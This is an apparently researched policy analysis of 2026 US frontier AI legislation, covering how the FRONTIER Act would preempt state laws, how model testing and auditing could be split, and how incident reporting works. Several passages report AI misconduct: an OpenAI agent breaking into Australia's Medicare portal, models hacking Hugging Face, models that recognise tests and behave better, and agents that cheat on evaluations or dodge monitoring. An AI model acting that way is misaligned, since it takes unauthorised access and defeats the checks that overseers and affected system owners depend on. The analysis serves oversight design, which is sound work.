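Obernolte and Trahan spent seven weeks revising the frontier part of their draft and narrowed its preemption clause, according to Capitol Releases, a site that republishes congressional press releases. On July 23 they introduced the revised text as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, with two other Republicans and two other Democrats (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

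The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill, sorts developers into three tiers. Each tier has its own duties and those of the tiers above it in the table.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any company that has trained, or started training, a model above 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model and report incidents |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework, hire a yearly auditor and register |
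| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development over three years | Retain a licensed independent verification organization |

The bill's tiers count spending as well as revenue, so it would require a safety framework from some heavily funded start-ups whose revenue is too low for the state laws to require one.

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them. If developers learn to build dangerous models with fewer than 10^26 operations, only a new act of Congress could bring those models under the federal rules.

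Section 9 sets the ceiling by barring states and cities from adopting or enforcing any requirement that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers on three subjects: disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits and verification of how developers manage those risks, and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of laws the clause targets.

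The word "new" could be read in two ways. It might mean obligations that states create after the federal act passes, in which case California could keep enforcing SB 53. It might instead mean obligations that go beyond the federal ones, in which case a state could enforce an identical rule. The sponsors' summary suggests they meant to displace all three laws, but judges who focus on a statute's text might give that summary little weight.

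The ceiling is also broader than the federal duties that would replace the state ones. It protects developers of AI models of any size, and it covers reports to government of "safety or security incidents involving an AI model" even if the incident is not catastrophic. A state could not require a company whose model was just below the federal threshold to report the theft of the model's weights, even though the company would not have to report it to the federal government either.

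The ceiling is narrower than it looks in other ways. Whistleblower protections would probably survive because they fall outside the three subjects. A state law requiring a kill switch or banning the release of unreasonably dangerous models would probably survive too, if the bill is read literally. The bill would block the modest rules that states have passed but leave room for the drastic ones they dropped. Developers would no doubt argue that a state release ban obstructed the federal scheme, as Honda argued about airbags, and judges would have to decide.

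Section 9 has a savings clause that preserves four kinds of state law:

- general laws that don't target AI developers
- rules for the people and businesses that use or deploy AI, as long as they impose no duties on developers over training, testing or release
- laws protecting children from harm by AI
- rules on how state governments buy and use AI

The first of these would cover most ordinary lawsuits for harm, and the third would let a state restrict what AI therapy products tell children.

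The June draft's freeze would have ended after three years, but section 9 has no end date. States would lose their authority on the day the act passed, while large developers would have a year to publish a federal framework and hire an auditor. For up to twelve months, developers that had followed California's framework rules since January 2026 might have no equivalent duty anywhere. A sentence delaying the ceiling until the federal duties begin would remove this gap.

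Groups that had criticised the June draft were more positive about the new one. Capitol Releases reports that Nat Purser of AVERI, a research institute that works on auditing AI companies, praised its "narrower preemption". ARI still called for changes in its July statement, *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026).

### How a state attorney general could enforce the federal rules

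The FRONTIER Act would give states a role in enforcement while barring them from writing their own rules. A state attorney general could opt in to receive the incident reports and risk summaries that developers send to the Under Secretary, as well as redacted copies of the audit reports.

An attorney general who had opted in could sue a developer in the state's name for breaking the federal transparency and reporting rules. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation, so a large developer that went 30 days without publishing a required framework could owe up to $30 million. SB 53 has the same maximum but no rule that counts each day separately.

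Before suing, the state must send a copy of its complaint to the federal attorney general and the Under Secretary. If it can't, it must send the copy on the day it files. The federal attorney general may then join the case, argue any point in it and appeal the result. If the federal government has already sued the same developer over the same violation, the state can't sue until that case ends.

The federal government can also take over after the state has filed. Suppose Illinois sues a developer in April for ignoring the developer's own framework, and the U.S. attorney general sues over the same violation in June. The Illinois case must pause. If a judge dismisses the federal case without deciding who was right, Illinois can resume. If the federal government wins a small penalty, or agrees to one in a binding court judgment, the Illinois case probably ends too.

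A federal administration that wanted to protect a developer could use this rule to replace a strong state case with a weak federal one. The Clean Air Act guards against that by blocking private lawsuits against polluters only while the government is "diligently prosecuting" its own case, so a judge can let the private suit continue if the government isn't trying. The FRONTIER Act has no such test, and adding the same wording would help.

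Even so, this is a sensible role for the states, because such cases need little testing expertise. Under pipeline law, states have the opposite role on interstate lines, where they may inspect for PHMSA but not enforce.

### From a ceiling to a floor

Events in the summer and autumn strengthened support for federal rules but did not settle what would happen to state law. After OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, ten House members, including Obernolte and Trahan, urged House leaders to act immediately (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026). Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

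On November 19, after Democrats won control of both houses, Trahan released a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act. Broadband Breakfast reported that the revision replaced the ceiling with what the summary calls "floor preemption", which would let states keep laws that protect people more than the federal act does. In an announcement carried by Targeted News Service, Trahan promised to release the full text later, but had not published it by November 29.

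On the same day, three other House members, Sara Jacobs (a California Democrat), Celeste Maloy (a Utah Republican) and Don Beyer (a Virginia Democrat), released an outline of the SAFE AI Act. Jacobs called it "a floor – not a ceiling". Maloy said it "leaves room for Utah and other states to set safeguards of their own" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). In early December the three members released a discussion draft, and Senator Adam Schiff of California announced the MONITOR Act, which would require a federal licence to release an advanced model.

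None of the three bills would displace stronger state laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". It adds that most of the SAFE AI Act would not take effect for 18 months, a long wait given how quickly AI is advancing. The delay would do much less damage under a federal floor than under the July bill's ceiling, because state laws would stay in force in the meantime.

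The table matches each proposal with the older arrangement it most resembles.

| Proposal | What states would lose | What federal law would add | Closest older arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | Nearly all AI laws, for ten years | No safety rules | Interstate pipelines, if no federal agency oversaw them |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Laws targeting model development, for three years | Transparency and incident reports | Nuclear: federal reactors, state-regulated uses |
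| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Disclosure, audit and incident rules, with no end date | Rules on the same subjects, plus emergency orders | Interstate pipelines, but with states enforcing |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | AI laws | A duty of care and power to block models | Nuclear reactors |
| Revised FRONTIER Act, November 2026 | Rules weaker than the federal ones | Much the same as in July | Factories under the Clean Air Act |
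| SAFE AI Act draft | Rules weaker than the federal ones | Safety standards and government testing | Factories, with inspectors on site as at reactors |
| MONITOR Act | No stronger laws | A licence for each release | Reactor licensing, but with states free to add rules |

The Clean Air Act's model for factories is hard to copy for AI because AI rules often can't be ranked by strictness. The Act usually sets numerical limits, and a limit of 50 tonnes is clearly stricter than one of 100. But if a state required developers to publish full results of biological weapons tests and federal law let them redact the dangerous parts, supporters of either rule could claim that it protects people more.

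A federal floor also has to specify whether courts should compare state and federal laws as a whole or rule by rule. If they compare whole laws, the revised FRONTIER Act might displace all of SB 53 because the federal act has higher fines and requires audits. If they compare individual rules, California could keep each stricter part of its law. An AI floor would work better if the Under Secretary kept a list of which state rules must match federal ones, as the NRC does.

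All of these bills lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027, so their sponsors will have to introduce them again. Democratic control makes a federal floor more likely than it was in July, but a bill would normally need 60 votes in the Senate, and President Trump could veto it. Hashim and colleagues report that Obernolte, whose support made the July version bipartisan, has not formally backed the revision, although Trahan says they are still talking. The administration no longer objects to every duty of the kind states impose. Its Super Intelligence Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. The hardest remaining question may be whether Republicans will accept a floor or insist on a ceiling in exchange for their votes.

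### Should the federal rules be exclusive?

Industry groups often cite the cost of state laws to support a ceiling. Broadband Breakfast reports an estimate by CCIA's chief economist that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, which depends on CCIA's assumptions about how much state laws slow adoption and how much AI raises productivity. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, so Congress can learn very little from it about three laws that require a handful of rich companies to publish documents and report accidents.

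The sponsors' argument that AI's risks cross state lines is much better, but it supports adding federal rules, not displacing state ones. If California's rules are too lax, people in Ohio may die, whereas if they are too strict, people in Ohio may get a useful model later or pay a little more for it. The costs of excessive strictness are real, but they don't make it as dangerous as laxity.

A better argument for exclusivity is that safety rules can work against one another. A model has only one set of weights, and a developer can't follow two incompatible instructions about how to test or secure them. Ordinary conflict preemption already covers such direct contradictions without a ceiling from Congress, but it would not cover two rules that a developer could obey together while each made the other less effective. A single regulator can also change a bad test quickly, whereas a state might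 take years to repeal its own version. Exclusivity makes most sense for technical instructions about training and testing, and much less for reports, which developers can send to several offices.

Most of the duties in the July bill, including safety frameworks, incident reports and yearly audits, had already appeared in state laws, which the states can cite as evidence of what they contribute. CSIS describes the states as "laboratories of democracy" for this reason. Supporters of a ceiling could reply that the experiment has served its purpose once Congress adopts the results. That would be more convincing if frontier AI were changing slowly, but the Hugging Face hack exposed a gap in California's law within a year of its taking effect.

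State law also protects against a federal office that does its job badly. Under the July bill, the Commerce Secretary would appoint the Under Secretary, who would write the rules, license the outside assessors and receive the reports. An administration that wanted less oversight could choose someone who would do little of this. State attorneys general could still sue over clear violations, but they could not fix weak federal rules, and a federal lawsuit could stop their suits.

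A federal ceiling on state AI law would be easier to defend if it took effect only when the federal duties did and covered only the companies subject to those duties. Congress could also let states act again on any subject where the Under Secretary missed a deadline to write rules. PHMSA took eight years to write the pipeline testing rule that Congress ordered after San Bruno, and a similar clause would have let states set testing rules for interstate lines while they waited.

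## Dividing model evaluation

No state tests frontier models itself. California, New York and Illinois rely on what developers choose to measure and write down, and the federal government can test an unreleased model only if its developer agrees to hand it over.

### Who tests the models now

Developers run most evaluations. Nobody else knows a model as well as the company that built it or has as much computing power to test it. But the company also chooses the tests, decides which results are worrying and has a release date to meet.

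Some developers also give private evaluators access to their models, including METR, a non-profit that measures how well AI agents work on their own. Companies sell evaluations too. In October 2026, Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) meant to help government agencies judge the chemistry risks of models, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Meta, which trains its own models, bought 49% of Scale in 2025, so an outside evaluator isn't necessarily independent of the industry.

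CAISI does most of the government's unclassified testing. It signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024 and has since updated them, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give it versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, because testers learn little about what a model could do for someone who got past its refusals if it refuses every dangerous request. Experts from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified facilities.

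This is good access, but no law requires companies to grant it. CAISI's duties aren't written into law either (Transformer, *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*). In June 2026 a House committee approved a bill that would write them into law and authorise funding (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026).

CAISI gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the UK AI Security Institute's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). That would pay for 33 specialists at $300,000 each, with nothing left for computing. The UK institute has more than 100 technical staff. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, puts CAISI's funding at about $15 million for the 2026 fiscal year because it includes part of a federal loan. It estimates that the centre needs $26 million a year to run basic evaluations and $84 million to be properly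 equipped.

The centre has also lost much of its independence. The administration hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House. By then the administration had renamed the centre the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but earlier bills use the old name. Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or mute its findings, while others thought being closer to the president could bring it more money.

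In June, administration officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cited the Wall Street Journal. The pause may not cover foreign models, since NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on June 16. The pause matters more to states than CAISI's small budget does, because they can't rely on test results they never see.

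The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), signed by President Trump on June 2 as Executive Order 14409, created a separate process for hacking risks. It told several agencies to build a classified benchmark of how well models can attack computer systems. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they share such a model with other trusted partners. The order does not authorise any compulsory licence or approval, and it mentions states only as possible users of defensive tools.

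The administration finalised the voluntary framework in August but had not published it by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the agency can catch its mistakes. The paper proposes using federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure buildings and don't depend on money from AI developers. That would add a second opinion without giving secrets to anyone new, but the centres would still depend on the same federal government.

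### Auditors in Illinois and in Congress

Illinois's SB 315 requires each large frontier developer to have a yearly audit by an independent third party. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the state does not license or oversee the auditors. The state also sets no minimum standard for safety frameworks, so an auditor can check only whether a company kept its promises. The auditor can do this entirely by reading records and interviewing staff, so the audit is not a model evaluation.

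The July version of the FRONTIER Act has both kinds of check. Large developers would hire an auditor each year to report whether they had substantially followed their own frameworks. Very large developers would also need a licensed IVO to judge whether the framework and safeguards were adequate. The June draft would have required an IVO for every large developer.

The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the IVOs. An applicant would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan covering its benchmarks, methods, staff qualifications and how it would keep up with new technology. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and developers would have to hire an IVO within a year after the first suitable one got its licence. If the first licence took another six months, IVO assessments might not begin until two years after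 the act passed.

An IVO could see unredacted records, speak to staff and examine systems. It would have to disclose in its report any important limit the developer placed on its access. The yearly auditors would have weaker access because a developer could forbid them to take notes or remove documents.

IVOs would report at least every six months, on this timetable:

| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
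| IVO sends its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time | At least every 6 months |
| Developer tells the IVO what it will fix | 14 days after receiving the report |
| IVO gives its opinion on whether the fixes are enough | 7 days after that |
| Developer reports to the Under Secretary and publishes a redacted version | 30 days after receiving the report |

If new information undermined an earlier finding, the IVO would have seven days to file a supplementary report. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment at any time, for example after an incident.

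The bill asks IVOs to decide whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. One IVO might put the chance that a model helps cause 100,000 deaths at 1 in 10,000, or 10 expected deaths, while another puts it at 1 in 100, or 1,000 expected deaths. They could agree on every test result and still reach opposite conclusions about the model. Nobody can measure such small probabilities well, so a developer would have a strong reason to hire the more optimistic IVO.

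The Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence of an IVO that had submitted a misleading plan, seriously departed from its plan, lost its independence or let its methods become obsolete. An IVO would also lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer ignored. This is a good rule because it gives an IVO a reason to document the problems it finds.

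The bill weakens that incentive by giving IVOs near-total immunity from lawsuits over catastrophic harm from models they assessed. The only exception is for deaths or serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct, which the victim would have to prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard than in most civil cases. An IVO that had followed the rules could not be found to have committed wilful misconduct. Congress could instead cap an IVO's liability or require it to carry insurance, and still let victims sue it for carelessness. Without some protection, a small firm might refuse to assess a model that could cause a billion dollars in damage.

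Developers would also choose and pay their IVOs. If there were six very large developers and three IVOs, each IVO would have two clients on average and would lose half its income if one left. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories hired their own pollution auditors, who routinely reported readings just under the legal limit. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and three other economists studied 473 factories there. For about half, they assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common pool and rechecked some readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories went on to pollute less. The economists changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show which mattered most, but Congress could easily copy all of them.

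### One safety review for a radioactive device

The national registry of sealed radioactive sources and devices, which both the NRC and agreement states use, shows how one evaluation can serve every state. A company that designs a new radioactive soil gauge for road builders, for example, sends its design, prototype test results, quality controls and proposed labels to the NRC or to an agreement state that does such reviews. One specialist evaluates the device, and a second checks the evaluation before the agency issues a certificate describing the device and the conditions for using it safely.

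When a road builder in another state wants to use the gauge, that state's officials look up the certificate. They still check whether the road builder has trained its workers and can store the gauge safely, but they don't test the gauge again. States without enough specialists can leave device reviews to the NRC.

Other states can trust the certificate because every reviewing office uses essentially the same criteria and the NRC periodically examines the states' work, including how they follow up reports of defective devices. But a bad review by one office affects every state.

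An AI version of the registry would need certificates that expire quickly. A gauge may stay the same for years, but a developer can change a model's training or safeguards within weeks. The certificate would have to name the exact version of the model, the safeguards in place and the ways people could use it. The FRONTIER Act already has a useful trigger for a new review, a "substantial modification", such as releasing a model's weights or letting customers train the model further.

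### How Volkswagen passed its tests

Unlike a gauge, a car can also be built to detect when it is being tested. Carmakers run most federal emissions tests themselves, on rollers in a laboratory, and the EPA rechecks some of the results. From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that detected the test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. The software turned the pollution controls fully on during the test and cut them back on the road.

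In 2013 the International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, hired West Virginia University to measure the emissions of two diesel Volkswagens and a diesel BMW on real roads. California's air regulator let the researchers use its laboratory, where both Volkswagens met the standard. On the road, one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides and the other 5 to 20 times, while the BMW mostly stayed within the limit.

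The researchers published their results in May 2014, and California and the EPA began asking questions. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and in December recalled nearly 500,000 cars for a software update. California tested some of the updated cars in the spring of 2015 and found that they still exceeded the limit on the road. In July it shared those findings with Volkswagen and the EPA. Both regulators then refused to approve Volkswagen's 2016 diesel models until the company explained the results.

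Volkswagen admitted the cheating on September 3, 2015, and the EPA announced it on September 18. The EPA's notice covered about 482,000 cars, which emitted up to 40 times the limit. The company later said that about 11 million cars were affected worldwide. In January 2017 it agreed to plead guilty and pay $4.3 billion in US criminal and civil penalties.

Federal certification had missed the cheating for about six years because Volkswagen knew exactly what the test would be. Independent researchers found it before California did, so the case supports giving such researchers access as much as it supports state testing. But California had its own laboratory and engineers to check whether the recall had worked. It could also withhold its own approval, though only because it had a waiver under the Clean Air Act.

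AI evaluations have a similar weakness. Researchers have found that frontier models can sometimes tell when they are being tested and may behave better as a result. CAISI has written about agents that cheat on evaluations. A second evaluator who repeated the same test would probably get the same misleading result, so a second evaluation is most useful when it uses different tests.

### Four ways to divide the work

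The table compares four possible arrangements. "Undercutting" means states attracting developers or auditors with easier terms.

| | Federal testing only | Federal test standards, state-accredited auditors | One evaluation that every state accepts | Federal test, with a state right to retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Undercutting** | None between states | Likely | Possible if developers can choose which state evaluates them | None, since states can only add tests |
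| **Duplication** | None | Low if states accept one another's auditors | None | Some |
| **Expertise** | One team, strong if Congress funds it | Many offices that must judge auditors | One team for each model | A federal team and at least one state team |
| **Secrecy** | Easiest to keep | Hardest to keep | Most states see only the certificate | Difficult for weapons tests |
| **Auditors chosen by those they audit** | No | Yes, unless the state assigns them | Depends on who evaluates | No |

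Federal testing alone looks best in the table, because most of the problems listed there come from having many testers. But nobody checks the federal tester. A single AI testing office could miss serious faults, as California's pipeline regulator did before San Bruno, or a president could order it to stay quiet. The turmoil at CAISI in 2026 makes this a practical worry, and making every state depend on CAISI alone would be risky.

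Having states accredit auditors is the weakest choice. If Illinois has to recognise other states' accreditations, developers can hire an auditor that Illinois rejected for never finding anything wrong but another state accredited. Otherwise, an auditor might need accreditation from fifty offices. Judging an auditor's tests also takes nearly as much skill as running them, and fifty offices can't all hire people with that skill. States that want a say could more usefully sit on the federal panels that advise on licences, which the FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary set up. Virginia, which is studying how to license IVOs, might do better to recognise a federal licence than to create its own.

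One evaluation that every state accepts avoids nearly all the duplication. It doesn't matter much who does it, as long as the evaluator is competent and the developer didn't choose the evaluator. For frontier AI, the evaluator should be a federal body or an IVO that the federal government assigns and pays from developers' fees. States evaluate radioactive devices, but letting them evaluate frontier AI makes less sense because fewer than a dozen companies make it. A state would still need to see enough of the result to trust it, and a certificate could show that much without revealing the test questions.

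Letting states retest models would provide the protection that the Volkswagen case illustrates. California could have an evaluator check whether a released model's safeguards hold or whether agents built on it try to escape monitoring, and neither test requires classified knowledge of weapons. Federal laboratories could keep running the weapons-related tests, and state officials with security clearances could inspect how they do it.

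Retesting would also cost little if states shared the work. A team of ten specialists at $300,000 each would cost $3 million a year, or $500,000 for each of six frontier developers. California, New York and Illinois could run the team together and let other states join. A retest shouldn't hold up a release, because delays add up when several offices must each approve the same product.

A retest is only useful if someone has to respond to it. California could withhold its own approval from Volkswagen, but a state would have no such power over a model unless Congress or the state legislature created it. A modest substitute would be to require the federal agency to act on a state's retest or explain why it won't, as PHMSA must when a state reports a probable pipeline violation. PHMSA gets 60 days, which is too long when a model is already in use, so 14 days might be better.

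The state would also need access to the model. It can test a publicly available model much as the West Virginia researchers tested cars on the road, although developers can close the accounts of people who probe their safeguards. Testing an unreleased model, or one without its safeguards, needs the developer's cooperation. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would bar a state from requiring a developer to provide access to a model for an evaluation of catastrophic risk. Trahan's November revision would probably allow such a requirement, since it lets states keep stronger protections, but the bill would be clearer if it explicitly gave states a right to retest.

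## Dividing incident reporting

States can share incident reporting with the federal government more easily than model evaluation, because a state office doesn't need a laboratory to receive a report. California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws that require frontier developers to report critical safety incidents. Both House proposals from the summer of 2026, the Great American AI Act draft and the FRONTIER Act, would have developers report to the federal government. The definition of an incident matters more than the reporting deadline, because a developer never has to report an event that falls outside the definition.

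### What a developer must report

The three state laws count the same four events as critical safety incidents:

- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and a person dies or is hurt as a result
- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is hurt as a result
- a model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk (deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count)

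Under these definitions, the developer of the country's most capable model would not have to tell any of the three states that the model's weights had been stolen unless the theft led to an injury or death. By then, the authorities would have missed their best chance to limit the damage, which is before anyone uses the stolen model.

The text of the FRONTIER Act that the U.S. House of Representatives received in July lists the same four events without the injury condition, so any theft of weights and any loss of control would count. The June draft also had no injury condition, but it left out deception, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. Neither the state laws nor the FRONTIER Act defines "loss of control", and the federal duty would depend heavily on what those words mean.

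| | Who receives the report | Deadline | When the clock starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| **California** | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | The developer discovers the incident |
| **New York** | AI office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | The developer determines that an incident occurred, or has enough facts for a reasonable belief that one did |
| **Illinois** | Emergency Management Agency and attorney general | 72 hours | The developer has enough facts for a reasonable belief |
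| **Great American AI Act draft** | CAISI | 15 days | The developer discovers the incident |
| **FRONTIER Act** | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | 72 hours | The developer has enough facts for a reasonable belief |

All five cut the deadline to 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Under the state laws, that warning goes to whichever authority is appropriate for the danger, such as the police, and not necessarily to the office that handles AI.

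Section 15(c) of the act that the Illinois General Assembly passed gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, though some published summaries give the limit as 15 days.

When a reporting deadline starts to run can matter as much as its length. A company could argue that it hasn't "discovered" an incident until its engineers have finished investigating, which might take weeks. A company with a log of the event would find it much harder to argue that it lacked a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a note from the law firm Wiley, calls New York's 72-hour rule a marked departure from California's and says the act creates "another unique state standard". The standards do differ, but a developer that reports to every office within 72 hours of forming a reasonable belief complies with all of them.

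Every frontier developer has to report incidents, whatever its revenue. But in New York and Illinois, the attorney general can seek a fine for failing to report only from a large frontier developer, so a well-funded start-up with little revenue could ignore the duty without being fined. The FRONTIER Act's penalties would apply to frontier developers of any size.

The state reports are short. A developer gives the date, the reason the event qualifies and a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and says whether the incident involved internal use of the model (Illinois's reporting form asks for this last item, but the reporting duty itself doesn't include it). Members of the public can also file reports. The state offices must review developers' reports, but the acts don't require any further action. The reports are exempt from public records laws, and the public will mainly learn about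 them through yearly anonymised summaries. California's first summary is due on January 1, 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, New York's a year later and Illinois's in 2029. Because there are so few developers, readers may be able to guess which company an anonymous entry describes, so the offices will be tempted to write very little.

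### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government released to parliament in November.

OpenAI had asked the agent, which was internal and lacked the usual safeguards, to research medical spending. Early on June 19, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health institute. It then turned to the Medicare portal, found a way to make the server run its commands without a password, and retrieved both public and non-public data. It also read parts of the server's program files and settings and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI later said it had found no sign that the agent had reached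 patient records or personal information.

OpenAI didn't notice the breach at the time. Its security team had documented it by August 12, after reviewing billions of evaluation and training runs. On September 10 the company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at its public address for security tips. Staff checked that inbox once a day and opened the email almost 36 hours after it arrived. They confirmed the weakness on September 15. The prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute didn't hear about it until nine days after the email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to disclose the breach (Kobie, 2026).

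The table shows whether a US law would have required a report. It assumes that the agent ran on a frontier model, that OpenAI's reporting period began on August 12, and that all five sets of rules were in force, although only California's was.

| | Would the breach count? | Deadline if it did |
|---|---|---|
| **California** | No | August 27 |
| **New York** | No | August 15 |
| **Illinois** | No | August 15 |
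| **Great American AI Act draft** | Probably, as a loss of control | August 27 |
| **FRONTIER Act** | Probably, as a loss of control | August 15 |

The breach meets none of the four tests in the state laws. It did not involve access to OpenAI's weights. An unsupervised cyberattack can give rise to a catastrophic risk, but the harm must exceed 50 casualties or $1 billion. Even if OpenAI lost control of the agent, the loss-of-control test requires a death or injury, and there was none. The agent attacked someone else's server, and there is no evidence that it deceived OpenAI. The company took eight weeks to notice, but a delay caused by not monitoring the agent isn't evidence of deception.

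The federal answer is less certain. The better reading is that a developer has lost control of an agent that breaks into a foreign government's computers when nobody told it to. But OpenAI's lawyers could argue that the agent was doing the job the company gave it and that staff could have shut it down at any moment. A company shouldn't have to settle that question within 72 hours. Congress or the states could add a plainer event to the list, such as a model gaining unauthorised access to someone else's computer system. That would have covered both the Medicare breach and the Hugging Face hack, and an engineer could recognise it from a log.

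Even the strictest reporting deadline would have removed only part of the delay. The breach went unnoticed for 54 days, and OpenAI then took another 29 to tell Australia. A 72-hour rule could have cut the 29 days to three, but it could not have shortened the 54, because the deadline would start when someone discovered the breach. Only a duty to monitor agents as they work would have helped shorten that first period.

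A bigger gap is that neither the state reporting rules nor those in the FRONTIER Act require a developer to tell the owner of the system its model attacked. OpenAI would have had to report to an office in Sacramento, Albany, Springfield or Washington. Services Australia needed to know because it had to fix the server, but under these laws it might still have heard nothing until September.

### When a federal report is enough

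California, New York and Illinois will each accept an equivalent federal rule in place of their own reporting rule, but on different terms. Section 22757.13 of California's Business and Professions Code, as reproduced by CounselStack, lets the Office of Emergency Services designate an equivalent federal law, regulation or guidance document if it also aims to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. A developer must tell the office before switching to the federal rule. The federal rule doesn't have to require that California receive any reports.

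The bill published by the New York State Senate copies this clause and adds one sentence, which requires a developer that uses the federal route to send the state office a copy of each report at the same time as it reports to the federal authorities. This takes the developer almost no extra work, and it means New York never depends on a federal official to pass a report along.

Illinois is stricter. Its emergency management agency can designate a federal rule only if that rule also requires independent audits equivalent to the state's own. This makes sense because the Illinois clause can excuse a developer from the whole act, not just from incident reports. But if a federal law covered only incident reporting, it would satisfy California and New York, and developers would still have to file separately in Illinois.

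The June draft's 15-day reporting deadline would have been too long for New York and Illinois, and its omission of deception might have disqualified it in California as well. The FRONTIER Act's reporting rules should qualify in all three states. That would not have mattered under the July version, which would have displaced the state rules. But Trahan's November revision would leave stricter state laws in force, and if it keeps the July reporting rules, these clauses could spare developers most duplicate reporting without any preemption.

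All three states can also accept a federal "guidance document", which need not be binding. If CAISI published voluntary reporting guidelines and a state designated them, the state could fine a developer that chose to follow them and then failed to, even though the federal government could not enforce them. This could be useful while Congress is still debating the issue.

### How nuclear and pipeline accidents get reported

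A hospital in Ohio that loses a dangerous radioactive source calls Ohio's regulator, not the NRC. It must call immediately if the source is strong enough or if someone has received a very high dose, and within 24 hours for many lesser events. The hospital usually also sends a written report within 30 days. Ohio has about a day after the call to report the most serious events to the NRC's operations centre, which answers calls at any hour.

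Less urgent events go into the Nuclear Material Events Database, which the Idaho National Laboratory runs for the NRC. Regulators in every agreement state can search it. If a soil gauge's shutter jams in Ohio, an inspector there can find out whether the same model has jammed in Texas. A state that doesn't pass on its reports risks a bad rating in its next NRC review.

Pipeline companies report to the federal government first, even for local lines that a state regulates. Within an hour of confirming an accident, the company must call the National Response Center, a 24-hour Coast Guard hotline that relays calls to federal and state agencies. The company has 48 hours to confirm or correct its first estimates of deaths, injuries and gas released, and 30 days to file a written report with PHMSA. Many states also want their own call. Congress asked for the one-hour limit in the law it passed after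 San Bruno, and PHMSA wrote it into its rules five years later.

Gas companies also have less room to dispute whether an incident is reportable. A release of gas is reportable if it kills someone, puts someone in hospital overnight, causes more than roughly $150,000 in damage or loses three million cubic feet of gas. The company must also report anything it considers significant. The AI laws require a similar judgement but contain almost no comparable numerical thresholds.

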